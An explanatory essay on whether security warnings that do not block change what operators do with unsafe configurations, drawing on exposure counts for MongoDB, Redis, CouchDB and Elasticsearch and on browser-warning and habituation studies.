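# Do warnings that do not block change what operators do with risky system configurations?

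## Warnings, confirmations, gates and refusals

Many programs can detect an unsafe configuration. A database program, for instance, can check at startup whether a password protects the data. Some programs stop when they detect a problem. Many others print a warning and carry on, so nothing changes unless a person reads the warning and acts on it. The makers of server software, hospital prescribing systems, driver assistance and AI agents all face this choice, and the evidence on its effects comes from all four fields.

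Suppose a small firm installs MongoDB, a widely used database program, on a rented server, sets it to accept connections from any address on the internet, and never turns on passwords. Anyone who finds that server can read, change or delete everything in the database. *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), a report for the security vendor Flare, describes scripts that scan for open databases, wipe them and leave a ransom note for about $500 in Bitcoin. Flare put some open servers online as bait, and within days all of them held a ransom note.

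The program on the firm's server can detect that no password is set and that its network setting lets strangers connect. Its makers could have it respond in four ways.

### Four responses to one unsafe setting

A warning is a message that a setting is unsafe, after which the system runs without any action by the operator. MongoDB, for example, still starts when access control is off, but it logs the warning "Access control is not enabled for the database" and adds that anyone who connects can read and write.

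The program could ask for confirmation, which holds the action until the same operator agrees to it. It would stop, display a warning that the whole internet will be able to reach the data, and wait for a keystroke. Web browsers treat suspect sites this way. Confirming requires a moment's attention from the operator, or only the keystroke.

A gate is a hold that lifts only when a condition is met, such as someone setting a password. The database CouchDB has one. Its older versions treated every visitor as an administrator until someone locked the system down, a state its developers nicknamed the Admin Party. Neighbourhoodie's *Why does CouchDB require an admin account to start* (2024), by a firm that works on the program, recounts reports of strangers installing bitcoin miners on badly secured servers. Version 2 required an administrator password for clusters but still let a single machine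 run without one. Since version 3.0, released in 2020, CouchDB prints an error and exits if no administrator account exists. The operator has to do a little work to meet this condition and cannot just press a key.

Under a refusal, the system does not run, or does not perform the function, in the unsafe configuration. For example, a data store could refuse outside connections until a password is set. Redis and Elasticsearch have checks close to this. MongoDB has a similar-looking but weaker protection. Since version 3.6, it has accepted connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes the setting, and a client elsewhere may see "Connection refused", as MongoDB explained when it made the change. This is a secure default, meaning a setting that is safe until somebody changes it. One command-line switch makes the server listen everywhere, even if no password is set. MongoDB's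 manual page *Network and Configuration Hardening for Self-Managed Deployments* says that operators must secure the server before they do this, but that is only a warning.

Research papers and product manuals often use "warning" for both a log line and a full-screen prompt that stops the user. The prompt is a confirmation, so results about it may not apply to a message that leaves the system running.

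### Who the operator is

*Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) defines operators as the people responsible for configuring systems to fit an organisation's needs. The term can also cover the organisation itself, but not the company that made the software or the people who only use the service. In the example, the operator is the small firm and whoever there typed the commands. The firm's customers have the most to lose from an open database but cannot see any message about it.

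People browsing the web often see warnings on screen, during the action they concern. An operator, by contrast, may configure a server once and leave it alone for months. The warning then appears at startup, in a log file or a command window, when perhaps nobody is at the machine.

In *Data automatically deleted*, a thread on MongoDB's own forum, ABELARDO_GONZALEZ reported that his data kept vanishing. His application ran as a background service on a Linux server, and he viewed the data from his own computer through Compass, a graphical program. Stennie, replying for MongoDB, listed the company's reminders, including a note in the installation tutorial and a startup warning that appears every time someone connects to an unsecured server with the mongo shell, a text-based tool. Nothing in the thread suggests that ABELARDO_GONZALEZ ever used the shell, so the warning probably appeared where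 he had no reason to look. He complained that no document had warned him.

Having the text available may not help either. In *MongoDB auto dropDatabase my data* (2017), an operator whose databases had disappeared posted his log file and asked what had happened. In that same log, the person who answered found the open network setting, the missing authorization, and the connection that had dropped three databases in quick succession.

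The four responses have different effects when a script starts the server. willemodendaal, reporting a problem with CouchDB, did not want to finish the setup in the web interface because server creation had to be automatic. In a scripted startup, a warning goes into a log. A confirmation either hangs the script or receives a yes that was written into it beforehand, possibly years earlier. A gate makes the startup fail, while a refusal lets the server start but cuts off its remote clients. People tend to notice both. CouchDB's developers had to consider automated startups when they built their gate, and Touzet's code change, *Refuse startup with no server admin set up*, includes a remark that it should work with systemd, the Linux program that restarts failed services.

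The person who runs a system may not have chosen its settings. Operators often start from container images, which are packages of a program and its configuration. Over three months, Morag found 763 images on the public registry Docker Hub with a command that makes MongoDB listen on every network address without a password. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. Such an image does no harm until someone starts it with an additional option that connects it to the outside network, and that person may never have seen the command that makes this dangerous.

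None of this means that operators as a group are careless or ignorant. Of the 221 current and former operators whom Dietrich and colleagues surveyed, 170 said they had misconfigured a system in a way that affected security, and the figure rose to 196 when the questionnaire listed specific mistakes. About 77% had come across misconfigurations that they attributed to one person having sole responsibility. The most common technical cause was the use of default settings. An interviewee who led a database team said that getting a new system to work usually matters more than finding out which switches make it secure. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through professional mailing lists and blogs, and nearly half worked in Germany, so these shares are a poor guide to small firms with no professional operator. The stakes are also higher for operators than for web users. *Security,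 Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (2020), a study of how administrators handle updates, argues that their behaviour can have severe effects at a much larger scale, since they run large systems that others rely on.

### What studies count

Studies of these designs mostly report one of four numbers, and each can mislead.

The click-through rate is the share of confirmations after which the person goes ahead anyway. It can't be computed for a warning that is only a line in a log, because there is nothing to click. A low rate does not prove that people understood the message. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent participants fake emails from shopping sites and observed how they responded to the browser's warnings. Two people thought the website was broken. Without reading the message, they closed the page, went back to the email and clicked the link again,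 four or five times. Both count as protected, and in a sense they were, because they did not click through. But an operator who mistakes a deliberate stop for a fault in this way may look for a way around it.

An override is the act of proceeding past a confirmation, gate or refusal by a route the design provides, and the override rate is the share of stops that end in an override. The official container image of the PostgreSQL database will not start for the first time without a password. Its error message mentions an option called "trust", marked as not recommended, that lets anyone connect without a password. In *Postgres errors in 10. Continuous Delivery to Dev with Docker Compose*, a thread on the Linux Foundation's forum, a user who hit this error overrode the gate by setting "trust" and reported that all was better. But the error message also shows how to set a password, using the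 word "password" as its example. If the user had pasted that in, the database would have started and a study would have recorded compliance. The override rate also excludes workarounds, where someone removes or avoids the check by a route the designers did not intend. For example, CouchDB has a setting meant for automated tests that replaces its refusal to start with a log message every five minutes. An operator who used it on a live server would get only a warning, and a count of overrides might not include him.

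The remediation rate is the share of flagged systems that a later check finds fixed. It is the most direct of the four measures because it is based on the state of the system, not on what the operator clicked. However, a fix can be hard to confirm from outside. Shadowserver, which scans the internet, lists each server by its internet address in the *Open MongoDB Report* it sends to network owners. If a server moves to a new address or its owner switches it off, a later scan of the old address may find nothing, just as if the owner had blocked public access. The rate also doesn't show why an operator made a fix. One operator in *Help*, another MongoDB forum thread, turned on authorization only after an intruder had removed all his databases and left one named "read_me_to_recover_your_data".

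The last measure is the number of systems still exposed. Dietrich and colleagues cite a count of over 40,000 open MongoDB servers in early 2015. Morag put the number fully open at 3,100 in January 2026. On these figures, exposure fell by more than nine-tenths, but they don't show that warnings caused the fall, because other things changed in between. MongoDB changed its default so that new servers no longer listened to the internet, and ransom gangs wiped tens of thousands of databases. Some owners will also have moved to hosted services or shut their servers down.

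The count also depends on the definition of "exposed". Morag found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible from the internet. Slightly over 100,000 of them disclosed some operational information, and 3,100 had no access restrictions. A headline about "exposed databases" could use any of these figures. Even the smallest group is mixed, since attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the 3,100, and Morag allows that the rest might be test machines with nothing worth a ransom.

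### False alarms and base rates

False alarms affect how much attention a warning deserves. A false alarm is a warning or stop on a configuration that would have caused no harm. For example, a developer who runs MongoDB on a laptop, with no outside connections and only invented data, gets the same accurate message about access control as the firm with its customer records online, though only the firm is in danger.

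How often a warning is false depends on the quality of the check and on the base rate, which is the share of checked systems that are dangerous. Suppose 15 of 1,000 database servers are dangerous. (This is about the same proportion as Morag's 3,100 among 200,000, though his count leaves out machines invisible from the internet.) If a check flags all 15 and one in five of the 985 harmless servers, or 197, operators see 212 warnings, of which about one in 14 is real. If 150 of the 1,000 servers were dangerous, the same check would flag all 150 and one in five of the other 850, or 170, so nearly half of the 320 warnings would be real.

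A maker could improve the ratio, for example by having the program also check whether the server accepts outside connections. If this cut the false alarms in the first example from 197 to 15, half the warnings would be worth acting on.

In *Add a flag to hide startup warnings*, Lombard, who works at MongoDB, asked for a way to suppress the warnings in the company's training exercises. Students there work in containers and cannot access the underlying machine, so Lombard wrote that the warnings were "not relevant to our learners". The shell gained a switch that hides them. This is reasonable for a classroom, but it means that some people will learn the program without seeing its startup warnings.

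Operators who see a warning can't always tell whether it signals a real risk or a false alarm. Gautam, in *Access control is not enabled for the database*, reported the message to MongoDB as a bug, and the company closed the report as "Works as Designed". In *The server generated these startup warnings when booting*, a user who asked about the same message learned that it was "normal and expected" with authentication off, and also how to turn authentication on. Both answers are correct, but neither user said whether the database was open to outsiders, which determines whether the warning mattered. Repeated false alarms may also contribute to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it.

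The harm from a false alarm depends on how the check responds. In the first example, 197 needless warnings added 197 lines to the log and used up some of the operators' patience. If the check had refused instead, 197 harmless systems would have stopped working, and some of their owners would have looked for the switch that turns the check off.

### What a fair test needs

A study of whether a warning works needs at least three groups, randomly assigned from the same population. One group gets no message, one gets only a warning, and one is stopped. Since a confirmation, a gate and a refusal require different things of operators, a careful study would give each its own group. Without the group that gets no message, the study would credit the warning with every fix that operators would have made anyway. If no group is stopped, the study can show that a warning works better than no message,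 but not whether it misses most of the benefit that stopping operators would bring.

The outcome has to be the same in every group, and it should be the state of the system some weeks later, because clicks can't be measured in groups that had nothing to click. The researchers would also need to follow operators who gave up, because a server that never starts would count as secure even though its owner may have installed an older version instead. The sample should include harmless configurations as well as dangerous ones, or the study will miss the harm done by false alarms.

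The phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues roughly fits this description, though it studied web users, not operators. All 60 participants made real purchases and then received fake emails. Nine of the 10 who got no browser message typed their details into a fake site, as did nine of the 10 whose version of Internet Explorer showed a small pop-up that any keystroke could dismiss. Internet Explorer's full-screen interruption, which let people continue if they chose, lowered the share to nine of 20, and Firefox's interruption lowered it to none of 20. In the terms used above, the pop-up was close to a warning and the two interruptions were confirmations.

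The gap between the pop-up and the interruptions is large enough to take seriously, even in a study this small. The evidence that the pop-up had no benefit is weaker. With 10 people in a group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, and the pop-up was a poor example of a warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and six of the 10 missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the input box. The researchers also assigned people by the browser they already used rather than at random, so differences between the users could account for part of the result. The experiment had no group for whom the page would not open. Every participant who met an interruption could click past it, and one who did so reasoned that if the browser offered the option of going on, the danger "couldn't be that bad".

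## How server software checks its own settings

A program that checks its own setup reads a setting at startup, compares it with a value that its makers consider safe, estimates whether the system is in real use, and then prints a warning or stops. The first two steps are easy, but the estimate, which is meant to prevent false alarms on test systems, is harder.

Elasticsearch, a program for storing and searching large collections of documents, goes through all of these steps. Its makers have explained why they stopped relying on warnings, but they have not published figures on the results. The best available figures are for Redis and MongoDB, two databases whose open servers outsiders can count.

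### Elasticsearch

An operating system limits how many files one program may hold open. Elasticsearch needs a high limit because it spreads its data over many files, and network connections count as files too. At startup it checks the limit against a minimum. *Bootstrap checks*, a blog post from about September 2016 by Elasticsearch's maker, Elastic, gave the minimum as 65,536 and mentioned 4,096 as the kind of limit the company often saw. A server with the lower limit starts normally but may fail under heavy use and lose data.

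Older versions logged a warning about this and carried on. Elastic wrote that people ignored such warnings. It expected others to read them while trying out the program, plan to fix the problem before going live, and then forget. Still others started the program in the background and never opened the log. Elastic's manual page *Bootstrap Checks* says more mildly that users "sometimes miss these log messages". These accounts include no numbers, so they do not show what share of operators acted on the warnings. But Elastic wanted newcomers to find the program easy to start, so it probably would not have made the program fail at startup unless it kept seeing the damage.

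Version 5 of Elasticsearch added ten checks. In what Elastic calls development mode, a failed check still produces only a warning, but in production mode it prevents the program from starting until the operator fixes the setting.

Elasticsearch tells the two modes apart by the network address it listens on. By default, it listens only on the loopback address, also called localhost, which other machines cannot reach. This is enough for trying it out. To join other copies in a cluster, it has to listen on an address that other machines can reach, and the original rule treated any copy that did so as a production system. Elastic thought 99% of people with a real installation would meet this condition, but gave no data for the figure.

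Elastic had briefly considered a simpler method, a setting that operators would use to declare that their system was in production. It rejected this because operators could too easily turn the setting off to get past a failed check. The network rule is harder to avoid for anyone who needs a cluster, because skipping the check would mean disconnecting from the other machines.

The rule can still cause false alarms. Some people opened a test copy to the network just to try out a client program, and the software refused to start over file limits that didn't matter for their test. Elastic added an exception, which a later edition of the manual describes. If the operator declares that the copy will never join a cluster, failed checks produce only warnings again.

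Mistaking a production system for a development one is the more dangerous error. Elasticsearch has one channel for traffic between copies and another for requests from applications, and only the first affects the mode. Suppose a firm keeps all its records on a single copy, and applications on other machines send it requests. This is a production system by any ordinary standard, but the program may class it as development and only log its warnings. Elastic acknowledges this gap in its current manual page, *Bootstrap checks*, and strongly encourages operators in this position to set an option that enforces the checks anyway. But the operators who most need the checks probably haven't read the manual and don't know about the option.

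This gap also limits what Elastic can claim for the refusals. Its support staff had traced some customers' recurring failures to a memory-clearing routine meant for small programs. The routine could pause a server for more than 90 seconds, after which the rest of the cluster might drop it. Elastic wrote that users of version 5 would not see this failure in production, because the program would not start with that routine. The refusal guarantees this for every system the program classifies correctly, which a warning could not do, but it doesn't protect the firm with the single copy.

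A check also protects only against the problems its makers chose to include. Most of Elastic's checks guard against crashes and lost data. One requires encrypted traffic between copies of the software, but only if the operator has turned on the security features. None of the checks in the current manual tests whether a password protects the data. *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017), by Rapid7, a security company that scans the internet, reported about 18,000 exposed Elasticsearch servers that January, 58% of them held to ransom. A server could pass a check on its file limits and still be exposed in this way.

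### Redis: from advice to protected mode

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory. Its author, antirez, designed it for private networks, and for years the main protection against exposing it to the internet was written advice. The advice wasn't hard to follow. *SoK* (2016), a survey of protocol designs, called the instructions for turning on Redis's security features "clear and simple" but called those for memcached, a similar program, misleading.

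Many operators left their servers open anyway. In August 2015, a scan by the security firm BinaryEdge found 35,330 Redis servers that required no authentication and about 118,000 exposed memcached servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). The report does not give the total number of servers of each kind, so these counts do not show whether the clearer instructions explain the difference.

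In November 2015 antirez conceded that the advice was not enough. He showed how quickly a stranger could take over a machine through an open Redis server by doing it to his own laptop. He was torn between making Redis convenient for people who knew what they were doing and making it less dangerous for people who did not, and he admitted to favouring the first group. Newer versions therefore came with an example configuration file that restricted the server to the loopback address, but a server started without the file still listened on every address.

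He did not expect the safer file to help much, because he thought operators who found that their applications could not connect from another machine would delete the line with the restriction and restart the server, leaving it open again.

Protected mode, added in version 3.2, addresses this habit. It takes effect when the operator has set no password and has not named an address to listen on. The server still accepts connections from outside, but it answers each one with an error and does nothing else. In the terms used above, this is a refusal, but it applies only to outside clients, and programs on the same machine can use the server normally.

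The error message includes the reason the connection failed, the danger and how to proceed. antirez thought this much better than a bare "connection refused", which gives an operator no information about the risk. People also see the message while they are trying to make an application work.

Its list of remedies is less helpful. Three of the four turn protected mode off, by a command, in the configuration file or at startup. The fourth is to set a password or choose an address. The command comes with a caution to make sure that the internet cannot reach the server, but the error ends with a statement that any one of the remedies is enough. An operator who takes the first suggestion and skips the caution leaves the server open.

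The Redis documentation predicts that protected mode will "seriously decrease" the problem, but notes that administrators can ignore the error and disable the protection. By June 2018 antirez had become less hopeful. He had searched Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and at first most of the version 4 servers he found returned the error. He then got a breakdown from Shodan of the open servers by version. Fewer ran version 4 than version 3.0, but a great many still did.

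He offered several explanations. Some people did not care, and others did not know they had Redis because another program had installed it. He had also heard of ready-made machine images whose installation script removed protected mode because customers wanted network connections to work at once. People who started a server from such an image never saw the error. He concluded that safe defaults that users can easily disable may prevent some incidents but will not make them rare.

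In *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining*, a post on the Redis company's blog, Haber (2020) wrote that administrators of the newer servers that remained open had deliberately disabled protected mode. Some surely had, but the machine images show that we can't infer this from the version number alone.

The official container image raises the same doubt. Protected mode was off when the scanning company Censys started the image for *Part 1* (2022), its report on exposed Redis servers. This is probably because protected mode would reject applications in other containers, which count as outside clients. An operator who opens the container to the internet then has an unprotected server without having disabled anything. This could affect many people, since *RediShell* (October 2025), a report by the security company Wiz, found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from container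 images.

### What the counts of open Redis servers show

Haber's claim of a decline is based on three counts, all from Shodan. He counted 9,916 unsecured servers in about 2017, Shodan reported 17,443 a year later, and the security company Trend Micro found just over 8,000 in April 2020. The figures rise sharply before falling to their lowest point, and Haber himself described the total as "constant, if not declining". He was writing for the vendor, so he also had an interest in the answer.

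Trend Micro's definition is also unclear. Its text describes servers with neither encryption nor a password, but a caption also includes servers that lack only one. In the same month, Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reported 13,590 Redis servers that answered a request for information without requiring a password, about 70% more than Trend Micro's total.

Results from other scans are also inconsistent. Security Affairs, in *Imperva's research shows 75% of open Redis servers are infected*, reported that the security firm Imperva queried 72,000 Redis servers listed by Shodan in 2018, and over 10,000 responded without an error. In 2022 Censys found slightly more open servers than BinaryEdge had in 2015, before protected mode existed, and in 2025 Wiz found about 70% more than BinaryEdge had.

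| Date | Source of the count | Redis servers found | Open without a password | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | BinaryEdge, reported by SiliconANGLE | not reported | 35,330 | unknown |
| About 2017 | Haber | not reported | 9,916 | unknown |
| About 2018 | Shodan, reported by Haber | not reported | 17,443 | unknown |
| 2018 | Imperva, reported by Security Affairs | over 72,000 | over 10,000 | about 14% |
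| April 2020 | Trend Micro | not reported | over 8,000 (unclear definition) | unknown |
| April 2020 | Rapid7 | 102,801 | 13,590 | 13% |
| September 2022 | Censys | 350,675 | 39,405 | 11% |
| October 2025 | Wiz | about 330,000 | about 60,000 | 18% |

The scanners looked in different places, so their results are not a sound test of whether protected mode worked. Comparing 2015 with 2020 would suggest that it did, while comparing 2015 with 2025 would suggest that it failed. Censys found Redis on more than two thousand network ports, the numbered channels on which a server can listen, while Rapid7 looked only at the usual one. On that port Censys found 30,956 open servers, more than twice Rapid7's figure, but the total number of Redis servers there had also doubled, from 102,801 to 205,652. Either Redis had spread or Censys's scanner reached more of the internet, and either would have raised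 the count of open servers even if people set them up as carefully as before.

The open share avoids part of this problem and shows no clear fall, but its denominator leaves out servers that scanners can't see. If an operator responds to the protected-mode error by closing the server to the internet, that server disappears from both the open group and the total, so the share may hardly move even though the error changed what the operator did. A proper test would need the number of Redis installations of each version, including those hidden from scanners, and none of these sources gives it. Trend Micro noted that the official container image had passed a billion downloads by 2020, but that figure doesn't measure how many servers were running.

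The best evidence that protected mode has an effect comes from Rapid7's single scan, which found 13,590 open servers and another 9,255 that returned the protected-mode error. Those 9,255 also had no password and strangers could reach them, so only protected mode was blocking access. It was therefore protecting about two in five of the servers that would otherwise have been open.

Many of the open servers were too old to have protected mode. Rapid7 listed the 30 most common versions on the open servers, and about 56% of the servers in that list ran version 3.2 or later, which includes it. If the rest had a similar mix, roughly 7,600 open servers had protected mode available but not in effect, while it was working on another 9,255 servers. By this rough estimate, protected mode was still working on a little over half of the servers that had it and needed it.

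Even this figure could be too low or too high. It understates the benefit by leaving out everyone who saw the error and then set a password or closed the server. But some of the 9,255 may have been forgotten machines that nobody needed to reach from outside. Nobody had a reason to turn the protection off on those servers, so they are weak evidence of what operators do when it gets in their way.

Old versions account for less of the problem now. In Censys's list of the ten most common versions among open servers in 2022, nearly three-quarters of the servers ran a version with protected mode. (Censys put the share higher still, because it dated the feature to version 3.0.0, while the Redis documentation gives 3.2.0.)

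A few hosting companies can also change the number of open servers. Censys found 13,359 open servers, about a third of its total, on one network belonging to the Chinese company Tencent. Rapid7 had already linked the most common open version partly to badly secured copies of Tencent's database service. If one company changes the image or service it offers, thousands of servers may open or close without any decision by their operators. Censys also found 406 machines that ran some Redis servers with a password and others without, so ignorance does not explain every case.

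The one data point from 2026 comes from files that an attacker left in a public directory, which Hunt.io (2026) analysed in *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files*. They included a list of 12,966 Redis servers, of which the attacker broke into 3,562. Hunt.io attributed the break-ins to missing passwords rather than a flaw in particular versions, since the victims ran releases from 2015 to 2023. More than a quarter of the listed servers were therefore open, but the list is not a random sample. Shadowserver, which also reports open MongoDB servers, may have a better series. Its *Open Redis Report* covers only servers without authentication, and regular scans with one definition would at least make the dates comparable.

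### MongoDB's change of default

MongoDB took a different approach and changed the default address that new servers listen on, as a user had requested in February 2012. According to MongoDB's release notes, the company's official packages for the main Linux systems listened only on the loopback address from version 2.6. Copies from other sources listened on all addresses by default until version 3.6.

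Shodan counted open servers twice after the first step, finding nearly 30,000 in July 2015 (*It's the Data, Stupid!*) and at least 35,000 in December (*It's Still the Data, Stupid!*). Because the same scanner produced both figures, this increase is easier to trust than most of the changes in the Redis table. By December, the most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, released after the default changed, although Matherly, Shodan's founder, had thought the new default might solve the problem by itself.

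Matherly concluded that many people were switching to a less secure setting, though he added that some might have upgraded and kept their old configuration files. The release notes suggest that some of these servers may instead have been open by default, because they ran copies from outside the official Linux packages. About 7,000 of the 35,000 servers still ran one of three old releases from the 2.4 series. The count shows that the first step did not quickly reduce exposure, but it doesn't measure how often operators undid the safe setting.

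MongoDB announced the second step after attackers had hit more than 27,000 databases, according to NetSec.news. No two available scans used the same method before and after that step. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a peer-reviewed study, found 12,276 misconfigured databases between October 2019 and March 2020, but its count combined several products and covered only cloud providers' addresses. Morag's count of 3,100 for January 2026 is far below Shodan's figures, but the ransom attacks may explain as much of the drop as the new default does.

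Recent scans still find tens of thousands of open Redis servers. The contrast with MongoDB could suggest that MongoDB chose the better design, but attackers also treated the two systems differently. They wiped MongoDB databases, which an owner can hardly overlook. On Redis, they often install cryptocurrency-mining software and leave the server running, so an owner may notice nothing and leave it open.

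### What research on secure defaults adds

The case for safe defaults goes back to 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that a system should deny access unless specific conditions permit it. In *SoK*, Ruohonen (2024) reviewed 148 papers on the idea. According to these papers, people may leave defaults alone because they lack the knowledge or skill to change them, fear that a change will break something, or assume that the maker's choice is a recommendation. In one study, participants were happy to use two-step login when it was part of registration, but would not go through the steps to add it later.

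Ruohonen also found that most of the claims about human behaviour in these papers lack robust evidence. Some results conflict with those claims. For example, one study found that people frequently changed the default settings of their wireless networks.

The database cases suggest a reason for the mixed results. Two-step login at registration does not stop people from doing what they came to do, so they can easily leave it on. But an operator whose application runs on another machine cannot use a database that accepts only local connections. As antirez noted, such a default does not work for most real users of Redis. They have to change something, and whether the server ends up safe depends largely on which change gets the application working soonest.

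For Redis in 2015, that change was to delete a line. The protected-mode error instead gave operators a list of options, the first of which was to turn the protection off. Instructions can have the same flaw. According to a ticket in MongoDB's bug tracker, the release notes for version 3.6 explained how to reopen a server to the network without telling readers to set up passwords first. CouchDB's gate, by contrast, leads operators to create an administrator account, which both gets the server running and protects it. Haber wrote that the commercial edition of Redis similarly blocks operators from creating databases without a password.

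A stricter default can also backfire. Some papers that Ruohonen reviewed describe security tools whose makers removed options for simplicity. Programmers then built workarounds and introduced new mistakes. One compromise is to keep the unsafe option but require people to select it explicitly, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) recommends for servers that connect AI models to outside tools. That would stop an operator from accidentally running a server without a password, but it would not help someone who starts a ready-made image whose builder has already chosen the unsafe option.

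## Why operators notice or pass over a warning

A warning in a server's log leads to a fix only if the program displays it where a person can see it, and that person notices it, understands it, believes it, decides that a fix is worth the effort, and then makes the fix. These steps are a shortened form of the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues developed in the 1990s from research on product labels and safety signs. Egelman and colleagues used the model to work out where the browser warnings in their phishing experiment had failed.

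Small losses at each step add up. If 80% of operators get through each of the six steps, 0.8⁶, or about 26%, fix the setting. Rewriting the message so that everybody understands it would raise the figure to 33%. The steps aren't independent, because an operator who already worries about security will probably do well at several of them. Still, a maker who improves only the wording will probably gain little if most operators never open the log.

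Most experiments on these steps tested warnings in web browsers, which limits what they can show about operators. The largest studies used full-page messages, which are confirmations. A confirmation is sure to be displayed and very likely to be noticed, so click-through rates are weak evidence of whether anyone would notice a line in a log. They are more useful for studying the later steps, which begin once a person has seen the message.

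### Seeing the message

A closer comparison for a log line is a passive sign, such as the padlock that browsers placed beside a web address. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, review several laboratory studies of these signs. In one, researchers tracked the eyes of 16 people who were browsing normally, and none looked at the padlock. In another, security toolbars displayed warnings about fake websites without blocking them, and 20 of the 30 participants fell for at least one fake. These signs were on the screen that people were using, so a startup message in a log file that nobody has open is probably even easier to miss.

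People may not read a warning even when it stops them. In a 2006 experiment that Akhawe and Felt also describe, 15 of 22 people quickly dismissed a dialog box about a faulty security certificate. Only one of the 22 could later tell the researchers what it had said.

To learn what people did outside the laboratory, Akhawe and Felt recorded 25,405,944 displays of confirmations in Firefox and Chrome in mid-2013, all from people who had agreed to share usage data. Some concerned sites that spread malicious software or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). The rest concerned certificate errors, where the browser can't verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just made a mistake.

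| Reason for the confirmation | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back from most of these confirmations, except for Chrome's certificate page. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, perhaps partly because of the setting. In one of them, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task.

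Chrome's high click-through rate for certificate warnings may be partly due to differences in when each browser let people choose to continue. By default, Firefox saved a decision to continue and did not show the warning again for that site, while Chrome showed it at every visit. If someone turned back from one faulty site and continued to another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites with certificate errors, so its click-through rate left out sites where people might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this omission could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

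The time people took to decide suggests that many who clicked through read little. In Chrome, 47% of them decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. People also clicked fastest through the most common type of certificate error. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue from seeing too many messages, but they did not study attention directly. Chrome asked again at every visit, so some people may have clicked quickly because they had already decided the site was safe.

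### Habituation

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured the loss of attention more directly. On five consecutive days, 15 people in a brain scanner viewed 260 images a day, including 160 security warnings. They had to rate how serious each warning was, so they couldn't ignore it. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where their eyes came to rest.

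The average number of eye fixations on the warnings fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in brain areas that process images also fell as the same warnings were repeated. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for the half of the warnings that changed appearance between showings, for example by gaining a symbol or a red background.

People don't normally see 160 security warnings in half an hour at work, so the same researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with people who were installing apps on their phones. Participants saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, but by the end they heeded them much less often, unless the warnings' appearance kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary by the researchers' university, reports that such changes led people to heed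 warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more often.

These results matter most for operators who repeatedly see the same message, like the startup warning that MongoDB's shell prints at every connection to an unsecured server. The same decline may affect doctors who get prescribing alerts all day and programmers who approve one request after another from an AI agent. But an operator who installs a single server and sees its warning once has no chance to get used to it.

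That operator may have got used to other messages that look like the warning. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people recruited online. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, under time pressure and for a small bonus. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a routine notification about their score. Each person saw one security message in place of a notification, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth, when they had already clicked away 14 notifications. The type of security message varied from person to person.

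One of these messages asked for permission to use the person's location and looked very similar to the score notification. The odds in the researchers' model imply that about 25% of people accepted it after the first picture and about 46% after the fifteenth. The share rose from about 25% to 39% for a somewhat similar-looking message about installing a browser extension. Acceptance did not rise for two messages that looked quite different. The researchers checked whether people were simply tired by showing another group a picture of a yellow duck. Those who saw it late did not dismiss it faster than those who saw it early.

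The evidence for carry-over is good for the location message but weaker for the others. The increase for the extension message barely passed a one-sided statistical test. The two messages that looked different were about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, and few people accepted either even at the start. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real increase. The messages were also about different things, so their appearance may not be the only reason people treated them differently.

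A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. It argues that carry-over is unconscious and may occur even when people can tell a security warning from an ordinary notification. Making warnings look different, or having people respond to them differently, reduced carry-over. It may be especially likely in log files, where a line about a missing password usually looks just like the routine lines around it. This is an extrapolation, because the people in these experiments clicked on messages rather than reading logs.

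### Understanding and believing it

Few people look for an explanation that a warning doesn't already show. In Akhawe and Felt's data, users clicked "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate confirmations, and nobody opened the technical details in Firefox's version. Chrome included the specific error in its main text, and users clicked through 82% of the confirmations about an unrecognised certificate issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. The type of error made little difference to what users did in Firefox, which showed it only in a later dialog.

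Chrome and Firefox also have different users, so comparing the two browsers cannot show how much the design of the warning page matters. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), therefore randomly assigned Chrome users to different versions of the certificate warning page. They recorded 130,754 displays over ten days. Users clicked through Chrome's own page 67.9% of the time, and a copy of Firefox's page lowered this rate to 56.1%.

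Most of the individual changes Felt and colleagues tried had little or no effect. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's page left the rate about the same, as did removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's page. An extra click deterred few people, since 98% of those who took the first step past the copied page also took the second. Felt and colleagues suspect that the text, the layout or the choice of default button made Firefox's page more effective, but they did not test these separately.

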